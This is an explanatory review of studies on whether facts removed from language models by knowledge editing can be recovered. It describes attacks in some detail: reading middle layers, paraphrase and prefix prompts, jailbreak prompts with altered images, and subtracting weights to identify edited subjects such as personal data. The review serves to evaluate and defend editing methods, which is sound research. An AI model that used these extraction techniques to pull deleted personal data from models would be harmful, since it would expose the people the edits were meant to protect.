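Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each part of each layer added to the score of the answer. In GPT2-XL, the edited layer normally contributed 0.13, but after a ROME edit it contributed 4.55, or 35 times as much. Attention in the following layers also spiked. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed less, and the attention spike came later, in layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer behaved much as they had before the edit. The researchers infer that the edit works by sending an unusually strong signal, which attention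 in later layers passes on at the expense of the original fact. They call this "overattention".

For Calder Optics, this would mean that the edit makes the signal for "Oslo" so strong at the end of the firm's name that later layers mostly pass on "Oslo", while the information that would lead to "Vienna" remains in the model. With the mask, the attention spikes disappeared and the contributions returned to nearly their normal pattern. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the mask removes the edit's signal at its source, so anything that depends on that signal should disappear. A more direct test would leave the edited weights alone and weaken only the later attention.

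The account may also help explain why paraphrasing a question can reveal the original fact. If an edit depends on the new signal overpowering the old one, rewording that weakens the new signal or strengthens the old one could bring back the original answer. Holmov and colleagues did not test this with paraphrases.

### Added text that brings back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial editing" for an edit that works on ordinary prompts but fails when certain text comes first. In their example, an edited model correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same prompt, the model completes it with Joe Biden again.

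They tried three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a question that contains it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 100% on the edited prompts alone. With the added text, the model returned the original answer in many of the test cases:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
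|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from failures. They started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited each one with ROME, MEMIT and MEND (an older method that trains a second network to make edits), and kept the cases where the added text brought back the original answer. The percentages therefore can't be applied to edits in general, and AlphaEdit's 72.5% is not the share of all its edits that are superficial. The results are still evidence against AlphaEdit, because it was not used to select the cases, yet with two of the three kinds of text its edits reverted more often than those of the methods that were.

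The added text describes or contains the original answer. To use the Wikipedia attack on Calder Optics, an attacker would have to put a summary of Vienna before the prompt, which requires already knowing the answer. Language models also tend to repeat words from their prompts, so the model might output "Vienna" without recalling anything about the firm. A control could use a summary of Lisbon instead. If the model then output "Lisbon" as often as it had output "Vienna", the original result would show only copying.

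If the model returned to "Vienna" much more readily than it copied "Lisbon", an attacker could try twenty cities in turn and see which one overrides the edit. The experiments do not show whether this would work.

Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. After ROME edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the original answer had an average probability of 57% when the added text was present. When they switched off the later heads that contributed most to that answer, its probability fell to 36%, while the probability of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%. These heads clearly contribute to the effect, but most of it remained without them. Some of the heads may have been copying the answer from the added text, so this experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the model's own memory.

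### Undoing edits from the weights

Someone with the edited weights may be able to undo the edit as well as read the layers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that needs neither the original weights nor any information about the edited fact. The method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Edits are largely concentrated in the largest pieces, so removing these can restore the model's original outputs. An attacker could then ask the restored model the question normally and might need only one guess.

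Removing whole pieces also undoes other edits the developer made to the same matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, instead shrink selected entries within the pieces. Their method also uses only the edited model, but it requires knowing which subject and relation to target. In GPT2-XL after ROME edits, it left the model's answers unchanged for 74% of the edited facts they wanted to preserve, compared with 21% when they removed the largest pieces. They conclude that different edits occupy fairly separate parts of the matrix, as long as there are not too many edits.

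Removing an edit does not always bring back the original answer, so the disappearance of the new answer is not evidence that the original fact has survived. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined edited models after fine-tuning on other data. When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model often gave a more common word of a similar kind instead of the original answer. In one case, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning changes much more than the edit, so it may have weakened the original fact as well.

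An attacker who has the weights from both before and after an edit can also identify which fact a developer edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* describes such an attack. The attacker subtracts the old weights from the new ones, which leaves only the term added by the edit. For ROME, that term is a column multiplied by the row (C<sup>−1</sup>k\*)<sup>T</sup>, so multiplying it by C gives the direction of k\*, the key for the edited subject. The attacker compares this direction with the keys of candidate subjects and picks the closest match. To find the relation, the attacker tries candidate prompts and looks for the one on which the model has become much more certain since the edit.

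After 100 simultaneous MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this attack identified 99% of the edited subjects from CounterFact. For 74% of the edits, it also recovered the original answer when the attacker could try the 20 most likely prompts. The attacker needs lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the right ones. The attack gets the old answer from the old model, so these results don't show whether that answer survives in the new one. An edit meant to protect Ms Marden could still reveal her name to anyone who has downloaded both versions.

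### From survival to a black-box leak

Among deletion edits with the same target, methods that leave more of the original fact in the middle layers also let paraphrases recover it more often. The fairest baseline for each attack is its success rate when an edit has practically no effect. In Patil and colleagues' two runs of this kind on GPT-J, Head Projection recovered about 99% of the CounterFact facts, and the rephrasing attack recovered 76%. The table gives each attack's success after a "dummy" edit as a share of these figures.

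| Editing method | Head Projection | Rephrasing attack |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 68% | 65% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 80% | 81% |

The match is very close, which suggests that both attacks may depend on how thoroughly an edit suppresses the original fact. But the comparison covers only three methods on one model and one dataset, and the totals do not show whether the two attacks find the same facts.

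The two attacks' recovery rates no longer match when the editing objective changes. After ROME edits that replaced the original CounterFact answer with a false one, Head Projection recovered 99% of the original answers, but the rephrasing attack recovered only 20%. After edits designed to hide the answer in the middle layers, Head Projection recovered 2% and the rephrasing attack recovered 28%. An answer can therefore be easier to recover from inside the model than from its replies, or the reverse, depending on the edit.

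Head Projection and the paraphrase attack can disagree because they use different prompts. Head Projection reads the middle layers as the model processes the edited prompt. A paraphrase produces different hidden states, so the model's behavior on one wording only partly predicts its behavior on another. To measure how closely the attacks agree, a researcher could run both on the same facts and check whether the answers Head Projection finds are the ones that paraphrases bring out. Invented subjects would serve as a control for guessing.

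Even fully reversing an edit would not make every original answer easy to sample. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, unedited GPT2-XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045. At that average, sampling 20 replies to each prompt would recover at most about 60% of the answers, and fewer if some answers were much more probable than others.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme gap in unedited models. They asked three models about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 replies to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never gave it in any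 of the 1,000 replies.

The classifier can only evaluate proposed answers, so it would not give an attacker the missing name. But an attacker with the weights and a list of possible names could use it to choose between them, while one with only black-box access might send 1,000 queries and never see the right name. If an edit leaves a fact detectable by the classifier but absent from the model's answers, both the rephrasing attack and leak@k will make it look safe.

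## Do newer editing methods, personal data and image models leak too?

The 2023 experiments deleted one-word facts, one at a time, from text-only models. Three later studies changed those conditions. Li and colleagues edited dozens of facts in the same model with newer methods. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2025) removed email addresses and other personal data. Patil and colleagues moved from text-only models to one that answers questions about images. Only the image study repeated the black-box test with 20 guesses. Its strongest attack recovered 45.5% of the answers after a simple deletion edit and 15.7% after the best one.

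| Study | What the edits remove | Attacker's access | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 to 100 facts per model | Replies only | Average word overlap of one greedy reply with the answer |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Email addresses, web addresses, social security numbers | Hidden states | Whether sensitive tokens are among 100 candidates |
| Patil and colleagues | One answer about an image | Replies, or hidden states | Whether the answer is among 20 candidates |

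### Turning facts into refusals

Li and colleagues tested whether editing methods could compete with unlearning methods, so they did not define an attacker or a guess budget. They took 217 questions about real authors and world facts from the TOFU benchmark and edited models to answer some of them with a version of "I don't know". Their main test removed 40 facts from Llama-2-7B.

Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tried three newer methods. AlphaEdit works like MEMIT but first adjusts the weight change so that it does not affect knowledge the developer wants to keep. If Δ is the change, P is the adjustment (a projection), and k is the key of a fact to be kept, then

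$$\Delta P k = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (W+\Delta P)k = Wk$$

and the layer gives the same output for that fact as before. GRACE stores its edits in a separate codebook that the model consults when an input matches a stored key. WISE puts them in a side memory, an extra set of weights.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. Before any edit, the model scored 0.82 on this dataset.

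| Method | Edited questions | Edited questions, rephrased | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

ROME and MEMIT score near zero on the edited questions only because they damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the retained questions either. ROME did well in 2023 when each model received a single edit, but here even 20 edits cut its score on retained questions to 0.27. A developer with many deletion requests therefore can't rely on results from single edits.

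AlphaEdit gives the best balance in the table. GRACE barely works, and rephrasing a question brings GRACE's score almost back to that of the unedited model, as one would expect when its codebook has to recognise the input.

GPT-4 wrote the rephrased questions, and the test scores a greedy reply, so an attacker with 20 guesses could recover more facts. Suppose, for simplicity, that AlphaEdit's 0.14 means that 14% of the facts leak in full on any one rephrasing. Four rephrasings would then expose between 14% of the facts, if the same ones leaked every time, and 45%, if each rephrasing leaked independently. Sampling several replies to each rephrasing would probably expose more.

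Li and colleagues also report a "probability" for the answer, which can't stand in for sampled replies. After AlphaEdit, it is 0.35 on the edited questions. If that were the chance of sampling the correct answer, at least one of 20 replies would almost always contain it. But the same measure is 0.82 after MEMIT, when the model hardly ever gives a correct answer. The appendix defines the measure in terms of an answer the model itself generated, so it may measure the model's confidence rather than its chance of leaking the correct answer.

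### Results on other models and other facts

AlphaEdit scored higher on the other two models. With 40 facts removed, it scored 0.26 on Mistral-7B and 0.52 on Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the three. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.85 on the retained questions, so the edits did little damage, but they left about half of the answer text in place. AlphaEdit's edits also often reverted when Xie and colleagues put extra text before the prompt.

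Editing had a different effect on facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, until it answered perfectly. They then used AlphaEdit to remove 40 of the answers. The score on those fell to 0.00, but the score on the other contracts also fell, to 0.01. The same model still scored 0.73 on real-world facts, so most of the damage was confined to the contracts. This may be because the contract questions closely resemble one another, and AlphaEdit protects general knowledge better than it protects facts similar to the edited ones.

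PISTOL also shows that a rephrased question isn't always a stronger attack. After editing with GRACE, the model still scored 1.00 on the edited questions, so nothing had been removed, but it scored only 0.22 on rephrased versions. It had probably learned these answers in one wording and struggled to recall them in any other. AlphaEdit's 0.09 on the same rephrased questions is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because the baseline is around 0.22, not 1.00. Testers need to measure that baseline by first running the rephrased questions on the unedited model.

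### Two ways to improve the refusals

Li and colleagues suggest two changes to how developers set up these edits. In the first, which they call self-improvement, the model writes its own refusal for each question before the edit. This replaces a stock "I don't know" with a sentence that names the subject, such as an apology for not knowing who wrote a particular book.

In a test on 20 facts, this lowered AlphaEdit's score on rephrased questions from 0.21 to 0.10, a difference of only about two answers. For WISE, the score on rephrased questions fell from 0.56 to 0.48, but the score on the original questions rose from 0.26 to 0.46, so the model revealed more when asked directly. For both methods, twenty human raters also judged the new refusals more relevant to the question.

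The second change, query merging, makes ROME and MEMIT usable. It joins several questions into one prompt and edits the model to give a single refusal to all of them, so the model needs fewer edits. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed 80 facts this way.

| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME, edited / retained | MEMIT, edited / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
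| 5 | 16 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.70 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.83 |

Using five questions per edit works well for both ROME and MEMIT, and the rephrased questions score no higher than the originals (0.03 for ROME and 0.04 for MEMIT). With two questions the model still breaks, and with ten it still answers most of the questions it was supposed to forget. AlphaEdit without merging scores 0.11 on the same 80 facts and 0.75 on the retained ones.

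Merging works only if all the questions have the same new answer. It could help Ms Marden, since questions about her city and other people's cities could all get the same refusal, but not Calder Optics, whose edit has to produce "Oslo". Like the study's other tests, this one did not include an attacker who samples many replies.

### Removing email addresses and numbers

Personal data is rarely as short as the single-token answers of 2023. An email address, for example, may take ten tokens.

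*REVS* describes an editing method built for such data. It changes a small number of neurons for each piece of sensitive information. A neuron here is one column of an MLP weight matrix, and the output of the MLP is a weighted sum of these columns:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The vector v<sub>i</sub> is the column for neuron i, and a<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the current prompt activates it. Multiplying v<sub>i</sub> by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, much as the logit lens does for a hidden state. The scores show which tokens that neuron makes more likely. REVS looks for neurons that strongly promote a sensitive token, then changes them so that the token ranks much lower. For example, an edit might move "marden" from rank 3 to rank 20,000 in one neuron's ranking of 50,000 tokens. Unlike ROME, REVS doesn't need a replacement answer such as "dummy".

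Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. The models had memorised the email and web addresses in their original training, and the researchers trained them to memorise the invented social security numbers. The team compared REVS with other methods, including MEMIT and two of the 2023 deletion objectives that hide an answer in the middle layers. REVS removed the data more effectively than the other methods and resisted extraction better.

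The extraction attacks read the model's hidden states and collect 100 candidates for each token of the secret. This candidate-set budget is not comparable with 20 complete answers. If a secret has three tokens and each is among its 100 candidates, the attacker still faces up to a million combinations. The test therefore counts leaks that would be of little use to someone with three attempts at a login page, which makes resistance to these attacks more impressive.

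Guessing can affect these scores too. A lucky guess of a whole social security number is very unlikely, but the number's middle group has only two digits. If the model treats that group as one token, a list of 100 candidates could contain it even if the model retains no information about it. The tester should therefore check that every token of the secret is present, or at least those that are hard to guess.

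None of the attacks samples the model's replies, so they do not measure how often a customer of the edited model would see an address. In the 2023 experiments, an edit that hid answers well in the middle layers could still leak them when an attacker paraphrased the prompt.

When the secret is personal, there is still good reason to look inside the model. In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that the right test depends on what the developer wants to protect. It may be enough for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text, but for memorised personal data they want the internal traces to be weaker as well, because an attacker who knows which model family a product uses can try methods other than ordinary questions. They conclude that no method they reviewed, including localised editing, makes a model equivalent to one retrained without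 the data.

### Attacking with altered images

An attacker has another input to vary when a model accepts images. Suppose a developer has edited such a model so that it no longer says where Calder Optics has its headquarters when shown a photograph of the building. The attacker can reword the question, alter the photograph, or both.

Patil and colleagues built a dataset called UnLOK-VQA to test whether deleted facts can be recovered from models that take images as input. It has 500 questions about images that require outside knowledge, each with altered versions of both the image and the question. They edited LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, by fine-tuning one layer with a rank-one change similar to ROME's. They used the threat model from 2023 and allowed the attacker 20 candidate answers.

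The mildest image attack adds random black and white specks. The next repaints an object unrelated to the question. In the hardest, one model writes a detailed description of the image and another generates a new image from that description. The question attacks, from mildest to hardest, add an irrelevant opening phrase, paraphrase the question with Dipper, and add a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get round a model's restrictions). The combined attack uses the hardest image attack with the hardest question attack.

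The table gives the results of the hardest attacks for three of the six deletion edits in the study.

| What the edit does | Altered image | Altered question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to give an empty reply | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Lowers the probability of the answer | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Hides the answer in the middle layers and the output | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |

The last edit was the best of the six against every black-box attack. It also did little damage, changing accuracy by about three percentage points on random questions and by less on neighbouring questions and images.

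The first row is relevant to the refusal edits that Li and colleagues tested. An edit towards "I don't know" or "dummy" had a Rewrite Score of 0.965, so it looked successful on the original question and image. With 20 guesses, the attacker still recovered more than two-thirds of the answers by altering only the image. Li and colleagues used a different model and editing method from this LLaVA test, so the percentage does not apply to their edits. But the result shows that answers may still be recoverable after a refusal edit, even when the score on greedy replies is low.

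Patil and colleagues' conclusion that altering both image and question works better than altering either alone is uncertain, because two tables in their paper report different success rates for the hard question attack. For the edit that lowers the answer's probability, one table gives 39.0% and the other 46.3%, which is slightly above the 45.5% for the combined attack. For the empty-reply edit, the figures are 79.3% and 34.3%. The image results agree across the tables, so the finding that the empty-reply edit leaks most against altered images does not depend on which question figures are right.

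The altered images may also give the attacker too much help. The researchers generated the hardest ones so that the original answer would still be correct, then removed unsuitable images by hand. An attacker who did not know the answer could not check that it still applied, and the new image might contain a clue to it. The 2023 paraphrases had the same weakness.

Some of the recoveries are probably guesses as well. The study gives no guessing baseline, and a picture rules out many wrong answers. Given a beach scene, a model that had never learned the fact could list twenty things people do at beaches and include the right one. As with the 2023 results, comparisons between edits are more reliable than the percentages.

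Where the developer makes the edit also matters. LLaVA has a component called the projector that converts image data into a form the language model can use. When Patil and colleagues applied their best edit to the projector, the combined attack recovered 57.3% of the answers, compared with 15.7% when they edited the language model. The Rewrite Scores, 0.954 and 0.999, barely reflect this gap. Patil and colleagues suggest that the projector acts too early, before the model has brought together what it knows.

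An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the edited model on unrelated data and then read its middle layers. This raised recovery from 30.0% to 41.2% for the edit that lowers the answer's probability. The extra training data contained none of the deleted answers, so the fine-tuning must have weakened the edit or made the old answers easier to read.

### Does a larger model leak less?

Patil and colleagues repeated two of their attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They used the edit that lowers the answer's probability, because their best edit was more sensitive to its settings. The larger model leaked less under both the hidden-state attack and the combined image and question attack. They suggest that scaling up could make deletion more robust.

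Two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend. The researchers also chose the edited layer separately for each size, the seventh in the smaller model and the ninth in the larger one, so a better choice of layer could explain some of the difference. To separate the effect of size from the effect of layer, they would need to edit several layers in each model and compare edits that did equal damage.

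Results from other models do not clearly match the LLaVA result. AlphaEdit suppressed facts better in Llama-2-7B than in the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B, and in the 2023 tests the smallest model leaked least after ROME edits. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, so they do not refute the LLaVA result. But they make it risky to assume that an edit will hold better just because the model is newer or larger, especially if it has far more than 13 billion weights, the size of the largest model in these studies.

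## Which editing objectives reduce the leakage?

How much an attacker can recover depends on both the editing method and the editing objective, which is the quantity that an edit raises or lowers. Patil and colleagues (2023) compared six objectives and found that none protected well against both black-box and white-box attacks. With ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the black-box rephrasing attack recovered between 20.1% and 29.3% of the facts, depending on the objective. White-box attacks, which read the model's middle layers, recovered between 1.7% and 99.8%.

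### The six objectives

In the formulas below, x is the edited prompt, y is the original answer and M\* is the edited model. A developer can combine any of the objectives with ROME or MEMIT.

Empty Response trains the model towards a harmless reply d, such as "dummy" or "I don't know":

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\max}\; p(d \mid x; \mathcal{M}^*)$$

The formula has no term for the original answer, which may be a weakness. After such an edit, the model might respond to the prompt about Ms Marden's home by giving "dummy" a probability of 0.99, "Leeds" 0.006 and "York" 0.002. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of "dummy", "Leeds" is the next most likely answer.

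Fact Erasure, which Patil and colleagues took from Hase and colleagues, lowers the probability of the original answer directly:

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\min}\; p(y \mid x; \mathcal{M}^*)$$

It leaves open what the model will say instead.

Error Injection is an overwriting edit, which raises the probability of a false answer y\*:

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\max}\; p(y^* \mid x; \mathcal{M}^*)$$

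Patil and colleagues used the false answers that come with the datasets. They included this objective only for comparison, because a model should not give wrong answers to sensitive questions. A model that placed Ms Marden in York could send a harasser to a stranger's door. But this objective is the right one for Calder Optics, with "Oslo" as y\*.

The Head Projection defence targets the white-box attack of the same name, which collects the most probable tokens from several middle layers. The defence tries to keep the original answer out of the top k tokens in a set of layers L:

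$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\max\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

Here D<sub>answer</sub> is the probability that the logit lens gives the original answer at layer ℓ, D<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the k-th most likely token there, and m is a small margin. Suppose k is 4, m is 0.01, and at layer 19 "cello" has a probability of 0.30 while the fourth token has 0.06. The layer then adds 0.25 to the sum. Once "cello" falls to 0.05 or below, with the fourth token still at 0.06, the layer adds nothing, and lowering the probability of "cello" further at that layer doesn't reduce the sum.

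The Max-Entropy defence instead makes the model as uncertain as possible at each of these layers:

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\max}\; -\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{v \in V} D^{(\ell)}_v \log D^{(\ell)}_v$$

V is the vocabulary, and the inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of one layer's distribution. For example, with four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.59, while four equal probabilities have the maximum of 1.39. If every token is equally likely, the original answer does not stand out. For GPT-J, both defences covered layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include the final output.

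The last objective, the Input Rephrasing defence, addresses the black-box attack. It applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and to a set X<sub>p</sub> of five paraphrases at the same time:

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{x' \in \{x\} \cup X_p} p(y \mid x'; \mathcal{M}^*)$$

Patil and colleagues generated these paraphrases with Dipper, the same model that they used for the attack.

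### Results on GPT-J

The first table gives the CounterFact results for a budget of 20 guesses, ordered by how much the rephrasing attack recovered. Damage is in percentage points.

| Method | Objective | Rephrasing attack | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Damage, random facts | Damage, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Error Injection | 20.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 1.0 | 9.6 |
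| ROME | Fact Erasure | 22.8% | 22.2% | 25.4% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| ROME | Head Projection defence | 27.8% | 4.4% | 20.3% | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| ROME | Max-Entropy defence | 27.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| ROME | Empty Response | 29.0% | 36.8% | 37.7% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| ROME | Input Rephrasing defence | 29.3% | 56.4% | 60.7% | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | Fact Erasure | 34.1% | 39.2% | 46.2% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | Error Injection | 36.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
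| MEMIT | Input Rephrasing defence | 41.9% | 56.0% | 61.5% | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| MEMIT | Head Projection defence | 42.8% | 19.4% | 38.3% | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| MEMIT | Empty Response | 49.3% | 67.1% | 72.6% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | Max-Entropy defence | 50.8% | 34.2% | 39.0% | 0.2 | 3.3 |

On zsRE, damage to random facts was at most 0.13 points for every edit, and the dataset has no neighbouring facts to test.

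| Objective | ROME, rephrasing | ROME, Head Projection | ROME, Probability Delta | MEMIT, rephrasing | MEMIT, Head Projection | MEMIT, Probability Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 10.4% | 20.7% | 45.1% | 32.6% | 89.7% | 80.6% |
| Empty Response | 13.0% | 36.8% | 59.1% | 29.3% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Fact Erasure | 15.6% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 22.2% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| Head Projection defence | 18.5% | 31.3% | 56.8% | 28.2% | 53.5% | 72.5% |
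| Max-Entropy defence | 18.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 29.7% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| Input Rephrasing defence | 29.1% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 27.8% | 46.0% | 57.9% |

### Which differences are larger than chance

A different sample of facts would have given slightly different percentages. For a success rate p measured on N facts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a rate of 29% measured on 587 facts, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is larger, about 5 points if the two results are independent.

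With ROME on CounterFact, four of the six objectives lie between 27.8% and 29.3%, too close for the test to rank them. Error Injection and Fact Erasure beat Empty Response by 8.9 and 6.2 points, and both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce. Fact Erasure's lead of about 5 points over the two middle-layer defences is borderline. Six objectives make 15 possible pairs, so one or two borderline gaps could easily arise by chance.

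The 2.7-point gap between Error Injection and Fact Erasure is well within the margin of error. But Patil and colleagues tested both objectives on the same facts, which can make a comparison more precise. The attack recovered 118 facts after one edit and 134 after the other. That difference of 16 would be convincing if the two edits had different outcomes on fewer than about 67 facts. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about 200. The paper gives only totals, so readers can't check how many differed.

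### Objectives that act on the output

Error Injection had the lowest black-box leakage with ROME on both datasets. This may be because a false answer of the right kind fits every paraphrase. "Glasgow" is as natural after "is located in the city of" as after "is in", while "dummy" fits neither, so the edit has to force the model to output it each time. A developer could test this by overwriting some answers with words of the wrong kind and comparing the leakage.

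The Head Projection attack still recovered 99% of the original answers on CounterFact, so the low figure does not show that the edit removed them. This hardly matters for Calder Optics, because its old address is outdated but not secret. The zsRE result with ROME is very different, at 20.7%, and Patil and colleagues do not explain why.

Error Injection also loses its advantage with MEMIT. On CounterFact it is close to Fact Erasure, and on zsRE it has the highest black-box leakage of the six, at 32.6%.

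Fact Erasure is more consistent. With MEMIT, it leaked the least on both datasets, and it leaked 15 points less than Empty Response on CounterFact. On GPT2-XL with MEMIT, the rephrasing attack recovered 17.7% of the facts after Fact Erasure and 50.4% after Empty Response. Empty Response trains the model to output "dummy" but does not directly lower the probability of the original answer, so MEMIT's gentler edits may leave that answer only a little less likely than "dummy". With ROME on zsRE, though, Empty Response leaked 2.6 points less than Fact Erasure, a difference within the margin of error.

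### Hiding the answer in the middle layers

Max-Entropy was the strongest white-box defence with ROME. On CounterFact, the Head Projection attack succeeded 22.2% of the time after Fact Erasure and 1.7% of the time after Max-Entropy. On zsRE, the rates were 41.4% and 2.9%. Max-Entropy also damaged neighbouring facts less than Fact Erasure did (6.3 points against 8.7).

Max-Entropy protected against paraphrases no better than Empty Response, which trains the model to say "dummy". On CounterFact, the rephrasing attack recovered 27.9% of the facts after Max-Entropy and 29.0% after Empty Response. On zsRE, it recovered 18.5% and 13.0%, respectively. Max-Entropy flattens the middle layers' predictions only for the prompt that the developer edited. Patil and colleagues call protection against both kinds of attack an open problem.

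The two middle-layer defences also differ in how well they withstand the Probability Delta attack, which neither directly targets. This attack looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between layers. With ROME on zsRE, it recovered 56.8% of the answers after the Head Projection defence but only 2.4% after Max-Entropy. Judging by the formulas, this may be because the Head Projection defence stops once the answer is just outside the top k tokens, so the answer's probability can still rise and fall noticeably below that level. Max-Entropy flattens the whole distribution, so no token's probability should change much.

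This advantage does not hold in every setting. On GPT2-XL with ROME, the Probability Delta attack recovered 41.4% of the answers after either defence. With MEMIT on GPT-J and CounterFact, the Head Projection attack recovered 34.2% after Max-Entropy but only 19.4% after the defence built against that attack.

The ranking changed again when Patil and colleagues (2025) edited LLaVA, a model that accepts images, with a form of fine-tuning instead of ROME. Their best edit, the Head Projection defence, leaked 15.7% when the attacker altered both the image and the question. Max-Entropy leaked 43.1%, almost as much as Fact Erasure, and Error Injection leaked 48.5%. Hiding an answer in the middle layers can therefore help against new wordings, but this seems to depend on the model and the editing method.

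### Why training on paraphrases failed

Training an edit on paraphrases did not reduce leakage to an attack that uses paraphrases in the main 2023 experiments. With ROME on CounterFact, the rephrasing attack recovered 29.3% of the facts after the Input Rephrasing defence and 22.8% after plain Fact Erasure. On zsRE, it recovered 29.1% after Input Rephrasing and 15.6% after Fact Erasure.

Patil and colleagues confirmed that the defence worked when the attacker used exactly the five paraphrases from the edit, but it failed when the attacker's wording differed at all. The edit had suppressed the answer only after those particular sentences. Suppose a developer deletes Mr Reyl's instrument using "Tomas Reyl is a player of the" and four similar sentences. The edit would not cover an attacker's question about what he plays on stage.

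They also write that the defence "never outperforms baselines" (Fact Erasure, Empty Response and Error Injection) across datasets and editing methods. The MEMIT results do not fully support this. On CounterFact, the defence leaked less than Empty Response (41.9% against 49.3%), a gap larger than the margin of error. On zsRE, it leaked slightly less than both Empty Response and Error Injection, though chance could explain those gaps. It never beat Fact Erasure in these experiments. Because the defence is Fact Erasure with extra prompts, that comparison shows whether the extra prompts helped.

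Over-fitting to five sentences explains why the paraphrases did not help, but not why they often made leakage worse. The Rewrite Scores suggest that weaker edits were the cause. These scores are comparable because both objectives use the same form of the score.

| Model, dataset and method | Fact Erasure | Input Rephrasing defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact, ROME | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact, MEMIT | 98.7% | 91.6% |
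| GPT-J, zsRE, ROME | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-J, zsRE, MEMIT | 91.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact, ROME | 98.5% | 68.2% |

On Llama-2, the original answer kept about 32% of its probability even on the edited prompt, and the rephrasing attack recovered 70.1% of the facts, the highest rate of the six objectives. The edit damaged neighbouring facts much less than Fact Erasure did (4.7 points against 16.2), as one would expect from a weaker edit. ROME has to find a single vector that works for all six prompts, and this compromise may suppress the answer less on each.

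### Where training on paraphrases helped

Comparing edits of equal strength would be a fairer test of the extra prompts, and one pair of results on GPT-J comes close to this. With constrained fine-tuning, Fact Erasure had a Rewrite Score of 95.9% and changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.0 points. Adding paraphrases barely changed either figure, but the rephrasing attack's success rate fell from 29.1% to 13.1%, a drop that sampling error cannot explain.

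The same comparison on GPT2-XL shows no benefit from paraphrases. Constrained fine-tuning did much less damage there, about 3 points, and the attack recovered 50.4% of the facts without paraphrases and 52.7% with them. Adding paraphrases may therefore help only if the edit is strong enough.

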